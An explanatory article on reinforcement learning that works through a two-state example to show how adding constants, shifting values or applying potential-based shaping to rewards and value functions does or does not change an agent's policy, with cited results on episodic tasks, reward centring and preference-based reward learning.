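# Additive constants and other policy-preserving transformations of value functions in reinforcement learning

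## Rewards, values and the rules that turn them into choices

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns how to act from a numerical reward that it receives after each action. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time. It may be a program or a robot, and researchers also use the same mathematics to model human behaviour. Most methods use a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation or action, and the agent chooses by comparing these estimates.

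Different rewards or values can lead to the same choices. For example, adding 100 points to every option on a list does not change which option is best. An agent's policy is the set of probabilities with which it takes each action in each situation, and a policy-preserving transformation changes the rewards or values without changing those probabilities. Adding a constant is the simplest candidate, but whether it preserves the policy depends on which numbers the constant is added to and on the rule the agent uses to turn numbers into actions.

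### States, actions and rewards

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each transition. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses a version with finitely many states and actions, a process that never ends, and rewards that may depend on the state, the action and the next state.

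A process with two states, A and B, can illustrate most of what can happen. In state A, the action "stay" gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent in A, while "go" gives a reward of 0 and moves it to B. In state B, "stay" gives a reward of 3 and keeps the agent in B, while "back" gives a reward of 0 and moves it to A. All transitions are deterministic.

Since the process never ends, a plain sum of rewards could grow without limit. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, which makes a reward k steps ahead count for γ^k times its face value. The discounted sum is the return:

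return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A reward of c at every step forever gives a return of c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.5, as in the example, an agent that stays in B forever collects 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6.

### State values, action values and advantages

The state value V(s) of a policy is the expected return from starting in state s and following the policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The advantage is Q(s,a) − V(s). *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as the benefit of taking action a once and then switching to the policy, compared with following the policy all along.

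The Bellman equation links these quantities across time. In its two halves, with r for the reward, s′ for the next state and π(a|s) for the probability that the policy takes a in s,

Q(s,a) = E[r + γV(s′)]

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The value of an action, Q(s,a), is its expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. The value of a state, V(s), is the average of its action values, weighted by the policy's probability of taking each action. A policy's advantages, Q(s,a) − V(s), therefore average to zero in every state under the same weights. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's from every state. For such a policy, V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a), so no action has a positive advantage.

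If "stay" is the better action in B of the example, then the optimal value of B satisfies V(B) = 3 + 0.5 × V(B), so V(B) = 6. In A, "go" is worth 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3, whereas staying forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The agent should therefore go, and V(A) = 3. The action value of "stay" in A is 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. This is higher than 2 because Q(A,stay) is the value of staying for one step and then acting optimally, which means going to B. The action value of "back" in B is 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is less than 6, so "stay" is indeed the better action there.

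### Greedy choice and Boltzmann sampling

Values do not produce behaviour until the agent has a rule for using them. Greedy choice takes an action with the highest action value:

a = argmaxₐ Q(s,a)

A greedy agent chooses "go" in A and "stay" in B. When the action values are optimal, this apparently short-sighted rule is also optimal in the long run, because the values already include future rewards. If two actions tie for the highest value, the agent needs another rule to choose between them.

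Boltzmann sampling, or softmax choice, gives every action some chance:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s,b))

The sum in the denominator runs over all actions b available in s. The inverse temperature β is a positive number that sets how strongly higher values raise an action's probability. When β is close to zero, the agent picks almost at random, and as β grows, it approaches greedy choice. With β = 1, the two weights in state A are exp(3) ≈ 20.1 for "go" and exp(2.5) ≈ 12.2 for "stay", so the agent chooses "go" with probability 20.1/32.3 = 0.622. In state B, it chooses "stay" with probability 0.989.

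| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Action value | Advantage | Greedy probability | Boltzmann probability (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1 | A | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.378 |
| A | go | 0 | B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.622 |
| B | stay | 3 | B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.989 |
| B | back | 0 | A | 1.5 | −4.5 | 0 | 0.011 |

The Boltzmann agent often chooses actions slightly worse than the best one but rarely chooses much worse ones. This is part of the rule's appeal as a model of imperfect decision-makers, and Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. Skalse and colleagues write the formula with advantages in place of action values, which gives the same probabilities because V(s) is the same for every action in a state and cancels from the fraction.

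The action values in the table, and the probabilities computed from them, assume optimal behaviour after the first step, although a Boltzmann agent will go on making mistakes. Its expected returns, about 2.73 from A and 5.90 from B, are therefore lower than the optimal ones. A related rule, the maximal causal entropy policy, has the same exponential form but uses "soft" action values. These replace the maximum over next actions with (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ), which exceeds the maximum most when several actions are nearly equally good. Pitis interprets the amount by which this soft value exceeds the policy's average action value as a premium for being able to choose. In the example, the soft rule adds to the value of state A because its two options are close, and the probability of "go" falls from 0.622 to about 0.55. Two papers can thus both describe an agent as Boltzmann-rational and predict different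 behaviour from the same rewards.

### Rewards, stored state values and stored action values

A designer can add a term to an agent's rewards, its stored state values, or its stored action values. A claim that holds for one of these often fails for another, so it matters which one a proof or experiment is about.

Raising the reward for "stay" in A from 1 to 2 increases the optimal Q(A,stay) from 2.5 to 4, because the agent can collect the extra unit repeatedly. A greedy agent now remains in A. The change also raises the value of "back" in state B from 1.5 to 2, because "back" returns the agent to A, which now has a higher value.

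We can instead keep the rewards unchanged and raise the stored V(A) from 3 to 4. An agent that stores only state values compares actions by adding each action's reward to γ times the stored value of the next state, so it must know the rewards and where its actions lead. Since γ = 0.5, raising V(A) by 1 adds only 0.5 to the value of "stay" in A. That value becomes 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, which ties with "go".

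An agent that stores action values can choose an action without looking ahead. If its stored Q(A,stay) is raised from 2.5 to 3.5, "stay" is worth 0.5 more than "go", while the values in B are unchanged.

Changing a reward creates a new task with new correct values, so further calculation does not undo the change. If only an entry in a table of values is changed, the entry is wrong for the original task, and further calculation can correct it. For example, with V(A) = 4 on the right-hand side, the Bellman equation for the optimal policy gives V(A) = max(3, 3) = 3. An agent that has stopped updating its table will keep the error and act on it.

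### What kind of number a value is

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by the transformations that preserve the information they carry. An ordinal scale carries only order, so any increasing function preserves it; his example is the hardness of minerals. On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful, and the permitted transformations have the form x′ = ax + b with a positive. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, and their zeros are conventions. The number doubles from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius, but the same temperatures are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" has no meaning on either scale. A ratio scale, such as length, has a fixed zero, so only the unit can change, and the permitted transformations have the form x′ = ax.

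The same test applies to an agent's numbers if they are used to produce its choices. A greedy agent with a finished table of action values needs only their order, so it still chooses "go" in A if 2.5 and 3 are replaced by 1 and 100. The same change would raise a Boltzmann agent's probability of choosing "go" from 0.622 to almost exactly 1 when β = 1. The order of the rewards, however, does not determine even a greedy agent's choices. If the reward for "stay" in B is cut from 3 to 1.5, the rewards still rank as before, with 0 lowest and B's "stay" highest. But V(B) drops to 3, so "go" is worth only 1.5, while staying in A forever is worth 2. The best action in A changes because returns add rewards together, and the sums depend on the sizes of the rewards.

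Economists and philosophers reached a similar point by thinking about risk. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts that ordinalists such as Vilfredo Pareto argued early in the twentieth century that choices reveal only an order. A person who takes tea over coffee and coffee over milk gives no evidence that tea is worth 3 to them rather than 100. If only the order of utilities were meaningful, the standard advice to maximise expected utility (the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities) would be empty, because utilities with the same order can recommend different choices. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, rain has probability 0.6. If the outcomes "wet", "dry with an umbrella" and "dry without one" have utilities 0, 5 and 10, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and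 leaving it at home has 4. If the utilities are 2, 4 and 8, taking it has 4 and leaving it has 4.4.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered the ordinalists in 1944 by looking at choices between lotteries. Their method assigns utility 0 to one prize and utility 1 to a better one. The utility of a prize that ranks between them is found from the lottery over those two that the agent considers exactly as good. If that lottery gives the better prize with probability 1/5, the utility is 1/5. An agent has a utility function of this kind only if its preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, treat compound lotteries like simple ones with the same odds, and satisfy independence, which means that mixing two options with the same third option does not reverse their ranking. When these conditions hold, the function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

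Those two choices remain open because changing every utility U to xU + y, with x positive, leaves the ranking of lotteries the same. Since probabilities sum to one, each lottery's expected utility becomes x times its old value plus y. For example, if three prizes have utilities 0, 1 and 3, the agent is indifferent between getting the middle prize for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of the top prize and the bottom prize otherwise. Doubling the numbers and adding 10 gives utilities of 10, 12 and 16, and the agent is still indifferent, since 16/3 + 20/3 = 12. Utilities of 0, 1 and 9 keep the prizes in the same order but make the gamble strictly better. The agent's choices therefore establish the relative size of the gaps between utilities, here one to two. LessWrong's *utility function* likewise explains that the content of a utility function is that one interval is a certain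 fraction of another, and that multiplying everything by 2 or adding 5 makes no difference to behaviour.

Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility applies to complete outcomes. In a Markov decision process, a complete outcome is a whole sequence of states and actions, and its return serves as its utility. Pitis shows that if preferences over deterministic plans satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the ranking of two plans that share a first action agrees with the ranking of what follows it, then value must take the Bellman form of a reward plus a discounted future value, although the discount may vary with the state and action. A single reward is only one term in a return, so even though a constant can be added to the utility of every complete outcome, adding one to every reward, to a stored state value or to an action value requires a separate argument in each case.

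Two questions therefore remain. The first is which changes to the rewards or values leave the policy unchanged under a given rule of choice. The second is what someone who sees only the policy, as in inverse reinforcement learning (the inference of rewards from behaviour), can never learn about the rewards or values behind it. The second question arises because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, no amount of data can separate two reward functions that would generate the same data.

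## Adding the same constant to every reward or value

Suppose a designer adds the same number c to every reward in a task that never ends. The new return is

(r₀ + c) + γ(r₁ + c) + γ²(r₂ + c) + … = old return + c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = old return + c/(1 − γ)

Adding c to every reward raises the expected returns V(s) and Q(s,a) by c/(1 − γ) in every state, for every action and under every policy, because the agent receives the extra c at every step regardless of its actions. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same. The gaps between action values within each state also stay the same, so greedy and Boltzmann agents behave as before.

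In the running example γ = 0.5, so adding c = 1 to every reward should raise every value by 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Solving the Bellman equation gives the same result. The reward for staying in B is now 4 per step, so V(B) = 4 + 0.5 × V(B), and therefore V(B) = 8. The action value of going from A to B is 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5, and the other two action values can be computed in the same way.

| State | Action | Reward before | Reward after | Action value before | Action value after | Advantage (both) |
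|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| A | go | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| B | stay | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| B | back | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | −4.5 |

This is a standard result. The course slides *Mini-Course 1, Module 4 Dynamic Programming* (2020) reproduce an exercise from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook in which students prove it. The next exercise is about whether the result still holds in a task that ends, such as running a maze.

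The offset c/(1 − γ) can be far larger than the differences in value that guide the agent. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loop of three states in which one transition has a reward of 3 and the other two have a reward of 0, so the average reward is 1 per step. With γ = 0.8 the three state values are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. With γ = 0.99 they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Subtracting the part due to the average reward, 1/(1 − γ), leaves 1.15, −1.07 and −0.08 for γ = 0.8 and 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01 for γ = 0.99. The level of the values rose about twentyfold, while the differences between states changed little. An agent that learns its values from experience must learn the level too, so adding a constant can affect how fast it learns, partly because of its initial action values, as Poole (2019) notes in *Comments on the first draft*.

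### A constant added to the value function

A designer can also leave the rewards alone and add a number k to every stored state value. An agent that looks one step ahead then computes

r + γ(V(s′) + k) = r + γV(s′) + γk

Adding k to every stored state value raises each action's computed value by γk, so the agent makes the same choice. With k = 2 in the example, the stored values become V(A) = 5 and V(B) = 8. In A, "stay" is then worth 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 and "go" is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4, so "go" still leads by 0.5. If the agent stores action values instead, adding k to all of them raises each action's value by k rather than γk, and the choice is still the same.

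In a discounted task, however, V + k is the wrong value function for the original rewards. If V satisfies the Bellman equation, putting V + k into the right-hand side gives V + γk, which is k(1 − γ) less than V + k. Raising every reward by k(1 − γ) makes up the difference, so V + k is the correct value function for the task with those higher rewards. For k = 2, the increase is 1 per step, and the stored values 5 and 8 are correct for the raised rewards in the table.

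If the rewards stay the same and the agent keeps updating its values, each full round of Bellman updates multiplies the offset by γ. With γ = 0.5, an initial error of 2 shrinks to 1, then 0.5, then 0.25. Throughout, the agent makes the same choices it would make with the correct values.

The constant must be the same in every state. If V(B) alone drops by 2, from 6 to 4, then "go" in A is worth only 0.5 × 4 = 2, while "stay" is still worth 2.5, so the agent now stays in A. The choice changes because only the value of "go" depends on V(B). Any reduction of more than 1 has this effect, since V(B) is multiplied by 0.5 and "go" was originally worth 0.5 more than "stay".

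### Average-reward values

In another formulation of reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its average reward per step over the long run and gives immediate and distant rewards equal weight. Instead of discounting, methods for this setting keep the sum of future rewards finite by subtracting the average reward, written ρ (rho), from each reward. The expected sum of the differences from state s onward is the differential value h(s). For optimal behaviour the Bellman equation becomes

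ρ + h(s) = maxₐ E[r + h(s′)]

There is no γ in front of h(s′), so adding any constant k to every differential value raises both sides by k and the equation still holds. The discounted equation doesn't allow this shift. *Efficiently Solving MDPs with Stochastic Mirror Descent* (2020) compares the two equations and notes that the discounted one has a unique solution for any γ strictly between 0 and 1.

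In the running example, the best long-run average is ρ = 3, which the agent earns by staying in B. For state A, the equation is 3 + h(A) = max(1 + h(A), h(B)), so h(A) = h(B) − 3. The pairs (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (7, 10) for A and B all satisfy it, and under each the agent should go to B.

Action values have the same freedom. *A Non-Asymptotic Theory of Seminorm Lyapunov Stability* (2025) observes that Q* plus any constant solves the average-reward equation and has the same best action in each state, so an algorithm needs to find Q* only up to a constant. Which solution it finds may depend on arbitrary details. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, present an algorithm called Differential Q-learning that updates the action values and an estimate of the average reward from the same error. Each change in the estimate equals a fixed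 number η (eta) times the change in the sum of all the action values. If η = 0.5 in the running example and everything starts at zero, the estimate has to rise from 0 to 3, so the sum has to rise to 6. Only one solution has that sum:

| Starting action values | A, stay | A, go | B, stay | B, back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| all 10 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 9 |

The agent ends with the same policy in both rows. "Go" has a value 2 higher than "stay" here, compared with 0.5 higher in the discounted version, because a step spent in A earns 1 but delays rewards of 3 per step that are no longer discounted.

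Researchers who want a single set of differential values have to add a convention. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) requires the values to average zero when each state is weighted by how often the policy visits it. The best policy in the example spends its time in B, so this convention gives h(B) = 0 and h(A) = −3. Adding a constant c to every reward then leaves these values unchanged, because ρ also rises by c and each difference r − ρ stays the same.

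The differential values have one free constant only if the policy connects the states. Under a policy that always chooses "stay", an agent in A earns 1 per step and an agent in B earns 3. Each state then has its own average, and the equation for that policy doesn't relate h(A) to h(B). *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* excludes such cases from its uniqueness result by assuming that the policy connects all the states.

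### When the agent can end the task

The derivation of c/(1 − γ) relied on the agent collecting c forever, whatever it does. If the agent can end the task, its choices determine how many times it collects c.

Suppose state A has a third action, "quit", which pays 0 and ends everything. With the original rewards, quitting is worth 0, which is less than 2.5 for "stay" and 3 for "go". Now add c to every reward the agent is paid, including the one for quitting. The agent collects c once if it quits and at every step if it goes to B and stays there:

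value of "quit" = c

value of "go" = 3 + 2c

Quitting is better when c > 3 + 2c, which means c < −3. At c = −4, for example, quitting has value −4 and going has value −5. The threshold is easier to find by comparing the rewards after the first step, since both actions give c immediately. "Go" then gives 3 + c per step and "quit" gives nothing, so the agent should quit once 3 + c is negative. The discount factor affects the size of the loss but not the threshold.

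If the agent is already in B, c must be more negative before quitting is better, because the agent must first step back to A and incur a negative reward for that step. Staying in B forever is worth 6 + 2c, and going back to quit is worth c + 0.5c = 1.5c, so quitting is better only when c < −12. When c is between −12 and −3, the agent quits if it starts in A and stays if it starts in B.

These thresholds depend on which rewards receive the constant.

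| Rewards that receive c | Value of "quit" | Value of "go" | "Quit" is best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reward paid, including the one for quitting | c | 3 + 2c | c < −3 |
| Every reward except the one for quitting | 0 | 3 + 2c | c < −1.5 |
| Every reward, and every step after the end | 2c | 3 + 2c | never |

The last row treats the end of the task as an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. With the original rewards, this state gives a reward of 0 at each step, which is equivalent to ending the task. Adding the constant to that reward too makes the task endless again and raises the value of every action in A by 2c. In the first two rows, the agent receives no reward after the end, so the level of the rewards matters. This raises the question of whether an agent's decision to quit could reveal a zero point in its values.

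More generally, a course of action that collects T rewards before the end gains

c + γc + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

or simply cT without discounting. A positive constant favours longer episodes (an episode is one run of a task from start to end), and a negative constant favours shorter ones. With γ = 0.5 the difference is modest, since one step gains c and an endless run gains 2c. With γ = 0.99, ten steps gain about 9.6c and an endless run gains 100c.

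Adding a constant to every reward does not change which policies are optimal, even if episodes vary in length, as long as the agent's choices cannot affect that length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a sufficient condition for preserving the set of optimal policies, which is that all possible trajectories from any given state have the same length. Endless tasks and tasks that always stop after a fixed number of steps meet this condition.

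### Step penalties and survival bonuses

Designers often deliberately use a constant to influence how long episodes last. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, describes a robot that receives −1 for every step before it escapes from a maze, which encourages it to escape quickly. The same textbook treats a hole of golf as a task with a reward of −1 per stroke, so the value of a position is minus the number of strokes still needed. Adding 1 to each reward makes every reward 0, so all ways of playing tie, including never finishing. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per stroke, so the best plan is to keep hitting the ball without ever holing it. Knox and colleagues make the same point with a grid in which an agent receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal. If the reward per step becomes positive, every optimal policy avoids the goal.

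A positive constant added to the reward at each step is called a survival bonus. It suits tasks in which an episode ends because something has gone wrong, such as a walking robot falling over.

The constant can become a problem when nobody has chosen it, as in the many systems that learn a reward function from people's preferences between pairs of short behaviour segments. In the usual model, the probability that a person prefers one segment depends on the difference between the two total rewards. If the segments have the same length, a constant adds the same amount to each total and cancels. Knox and colleagues point out that such data therefore cannot identify the constant, even though it may determine whether reaching the goal is worthwhile. In their episodic grid worlds, learning from either human or artificially generated preferences performed catastrophically without a correction. They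 suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers so often force every task to have a fixed length.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one correction, which is to continue each finished episode with endless transitions that pay 0. The zero gives the learned rewards a reference point. The paper also notes that the problem disappears if the agent uses the learned function directly to score actions and takes the highest-scoring one, because a constant then raises every action's score equally. The constant causes a problem only if the agent treats the scores as rewards and adds them up over episodes of different lengths.

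A related bias appeared in the 2010s in adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. A classifier called the discriminator is trained to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and its output D(s,a) lies between 0 and 1. The agent earns more reward for actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examined two common ways of turning this output into a reward. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it acts as a survival bonus, while log D is never positive, so it acts as a step penalty. Both methods implicitly assigned 0 to everything after the end of an episode.

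The example has a start state, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes straight through, while another policy goes from the middle back to the start once before heading for the goal. With the first formula, the step from start to middle earns about 0.30, the step from middle to goal about 0.48, and the step backwards, which the expert never takes, close to 0. With γ = 0.99, the return is about 0.77 for the expert's route and about 1.06 for the detour, so the agent does better by repeating part of the expert's route than by going straight to the goal.

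Kostrikov and colleagues tested the effect of a constant reward by using an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every state and action, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and no information about the expert. This reward would make all policies equally good in an endless task. On Hopper, a simulated robot task that normally includes a survival bonus, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than a method that copied the expert's actions. Success on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has learned anything from the demonstrations.

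*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* addresses this by learning a reward for the absorbing state as well. The discriminator's input includes whether an episode has ended, so it can learn whether the expert tends to reach that state. In tests on simulated robot-arm tasks where speed mattered, an agent with the always-positive reward and no special treatment of endings failed completely despite having 600 demonstrations, while the corrected method quickly learned to imitate them. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy behaviour, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end episodes early.

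### Centred rewards in tasks that end

Reward centring subtracts a running estimate b of the average reward from each reward. In an endless task this is a uniform shift with c = −b, and Naik and colleagues used it to remove the large offset from discounted values. In a task that can end, it may change the best policy. In the running example with "quit", the best policy earns 3 per step in the long run. Subtracting 3 from every reward gives c = −3, the threshold at which "go" and "quit" are both worth −3.

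De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, repair the method by giving the end of the episode a value of its own. Since an ending is equivalent to an absorbing state that pays 0 forever, centring should turn each of those zeros into −b. The discounted sum of these payments is

V(end) = −b/(1 − γ)

With b = 3 and γ = 0.5, this is −6. Quitting is then worth −3 + 0.5 × (−6) = −6, while "go" is still worth −3, so the gap between the two actions is 3, as it was originally. The agent does not have to simulate any steps after the end, because the formula already includes them.

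The effect is even clearer in a maze with a reward of −1 per step. If b settles at −1, every centred reward is 0, and without the repair the agent has no reason to look for the exit. With γ = 0.9, the repair gives the exit a value of 10, which becomes the agent's only incentive to finish. A state d steps away then has a value of 10 × 0.9^d, so the agent should still take the shortest route.

De Asis and colleagues derive the terminal value from potential shaping, a general method of changing rewards using a function of the state called the potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025) use the same link in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. They show that a uniform reward shift of c corresponds to a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state, but that the potential must be zero where an episode ends. They point out that an earlier analysis of constant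 reward shifts omitted this last condition. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a broader requirement, that any shaping term left over at the end must not depend on the agent's actions. Setting the potential to zero in every terminal state is one way to meet it.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the terminal value −b/(1 − γ) is undefined. For this case, De Asis and colleagues let b stand for an offset in the values instead of the rewards. A value shift of k matches a reward shift of k(1 − γ), so the agent subtracts (1 − γ)b from the reward at each ordinary step. It subtracts b at the last step. When γ = 1, the agent subtracts nothing until the last step, so the return of every episode that ends is reduced by b, however long the episode lasts.

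The shaping argument treats b as fixed, but a learning agent keeps changing it. De Asis and colleagues therefore prove that b and the values converge when the agent learns them together, with or without discounting in tasks that end. The proof covers evaluating a fixed policy with values that are linear in a set of state features, and it assumes that no combination of those features can reproduce the constant b. A table with one entry per state violates this assumption because raising every entry has the same effect as raising b. In that case, only the sum of b and each entry has a unique correct value. The proof doesn't cover learning a better policy at the same time or using a neural network, and the evidence for those cases is experimental.

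Those experiments compare repaired centring with ordinary uncentred learning. In a 10 × 10 grid, centring helped considerably when each step gave a reward of −1 and made little difference when the only reward was 1 at the goal. With neural networks that learned from each transition as it arrived, centring improved results on four of five simplified Atari games and two of five simulated robot tasks, and the rest were about level. Centring had some advantage in the comparison because the team chose the best of six settings for how quickly b adapts, and the uncentred versions have no such setting. The experiments did not test centring without the terminal value, so the evidence that the repair is needed is mathematical.

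## Adding a different constant in each state

If an agent chooses from stored action values, a designer can add a different number in each state without affecting its choices. Suppose the designer adds 10 to both action values in A and subtracts 4 from both in B. The value of "go" is still 0.5 higher than that of "stay" in A, and the value of "stay" is still 4.5 higher than that of "back" in B. The numbers can differ because the agent never compares an action in A with an action in B.

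Adding a different constant to the rewards in each state can change the optimal policy, because the rewards in a state also affect the value of getting there. If the designer subtracts 2 from both rewards in B, staying there gives a reward of 1 per step and V(B) drops from 6 to 2. Going from A to B is then worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1, while staying in A forever is worth 2, so the agent now stays in A.

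The designer can fix this by adding 1 to the reward for every step that ends in B. The agent loses 2 one step after it arrives in B. With γ = 0.5, that loss is discounted to 1 at the time of the move, so the extra 1 cancels it. The reward for "go" is then 1, the reward for "back" is −2, and the reward for "stay" in B is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, because staying also ends in B. With these rewards the agent goes to B and stays there, as it did originally.

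### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general rule. The designer chooses any function Φ (phi) of the state, called the potential, and adds to the reward for each transition from s to s′ the term

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The repair above is the case Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2. Extra rewards that guide a learning agent are called shaping rewards, a term from experimental psychology. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues describe how B. F. Skinner taught a rat to push a lever by rewarding any movement towards it.

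Over a whole run, almost all of the added terms cancel. The first three contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The agent gains the potential of a state when it arrives and loses the same discounted amount at the next step. After n steps the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first part shrinks to zero, and the return changes by −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Every action value in a state therefore falls by the same amount:

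new Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

new V(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of seminar slides, goes through a proof that uses the Bellman equation instead. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for the optimal action values, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the expectation, gives

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′))]

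The terms r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) make up the new reward, so Q − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the new task. With discounting, this equation has only one solution, so Q − Φ gives the new optimal action values.

| State | Action | Old reward | Added term | New reward | Old action value | New action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A | go | 0 | +1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
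| B | stay | 3 | −1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| B | back | 0 | −2 | −2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Both actions in A now give a reward of 1, but "go" is still worth 0.5 more because it leads to a better state. In B, both action values fell by 2. Greedy and Boltzmann agents that use these values follow the same policies as before, because the differences between action values within each state are unchanged.

Klassen points out that the identity holds for any policy. A policy whose expected return is 0.1 below the optimum in the original task is also 0.1 below the optimum in the shaped task. So if an agent trained on shaped rewards learns a nearly optimal policy, that policy is equally close to optimal in the original task.

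### Advantages as rewards

If the potential is the optimal value function itself, each new reward is r + γV(s′) − V(s). Its expected value is Q(s,a) − V(s), which is the advantage. In the example, Φ(A) = 3 and Φ(B) = 6:

| State | Action | r + γV(s′) − V(s) | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1 + 1.5 − 3 | −0.5 |
| A | go | 0 + 3 − 3 | 0 |
| B | stay | 3 + 3 − 6 | 0 |
| B | back | 0 + 1.5 − 6 | −4.5 |

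No action now earns more than zero. An agent following the best policy originally earned 3 per step in B and now earns exactly zero at every step, but its behaviour is the same. Potential shaping therefore limits what an observer can infer about rewards from behaviour. Skalse and colleagues study this problem in general.

All the new state values are zero, so the agent can find the best action by comparing immediate rewards. Even an agent with γ = 0, which ignores the future, would act optimally on these rewards. With the original rewards, it would stay in A to collect 1 instead of 0. In an environment with random transitions, the new reward equals the advantage only on average, so a lucky transition can give a reward above zero.

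In practice the potential is an estimate of the optimal values, since a designer who knew them would not need to train the agent. Klassen describes a grid from the 1999 paper in which each step has a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random one. The agent makes roughly 0.8 steps of progress per move, so a reasonable estimate of a square's value is −d/0.8, where d is its distance to the goal. A bad estimate does not change the optimal policy but can affect how fast the agent finds it. One reason is that shaping has the same effect on an agent's updates as starting it with different action values, which Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*.

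### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved that a fixed term F preserves optimal policies for all transition probabilities and all original rewards only if it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Adding any other F makes the agent choose a suboptimal policy in at least one environment. According to the lecture notes *Inverse RL*, a larger class of changes may preserve optimal policies if the transitions and the original rewards are fixed in advance.

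For example, suppose a designer subtracts 2 from the reward for "back" in B and changes nothing else. No potential produces this change. The rewards for staying in A and staying in B are unchanged, so (γ − 1)Φ must be zero in both states. Both potentials are therefore zero, which would leave the reward for "back" unchanged too. In the running example, the penalty does not affect the best action in B, because "back" was already worse than staying. But if the reward for staying in B is 0 instead of 3, the best plan in B is to go back to A, which is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. The penalty lowers this to −1, so the agent stays in B forever for a total of 0.

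Doubling every reward also preserves the optimal policies, even though this adds r to each reward r, and r usually doesn't have the potential form. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about adding the same fixed F to all possible reward functions, because the amount added by doubling depends on the original rewards. Ng and colleagues list positive scaling as a separate permitted change. The proof of necessity also relies on an assumption about the environment's transitions, and the course notes *Reward Shaping* credit a 2022 paper by Jenner and colleagues with a similar result under weaker assumptions.

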